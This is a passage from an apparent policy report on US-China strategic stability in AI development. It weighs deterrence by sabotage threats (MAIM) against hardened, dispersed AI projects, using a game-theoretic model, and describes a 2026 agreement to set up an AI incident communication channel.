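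Stronger defences conflict most directly with MAIM. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic.

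Both positions follow from the models under different assumptions about the rival. In Kydd's game with g at 0.5, reducing l, the loss from being struck first, from 2 to 1 raises the highest level of mistrust at which peace can hold from 20 to 33 percent. Two states that only want security should therefore welcome stronger defences. But if one wants dominance, the same defences help it finish its project. Delaney likewise recommends hardened datacenters to those who would rather see the United States race, and remote, less protected ones to those who prefer MAIM.

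### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American text uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange was due by November, and Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) links it to that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

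Each government announced the channel in one sentence that doesn't define an incident or mention sabotage. The announced measures include talks and contact but not inspections, waiting periods or shared forensics. In the hypothetical case, A could use such a channel to tell B about the failed training run before attacking the cooling system, but A would learn little if B denied involvement without offering evidence.
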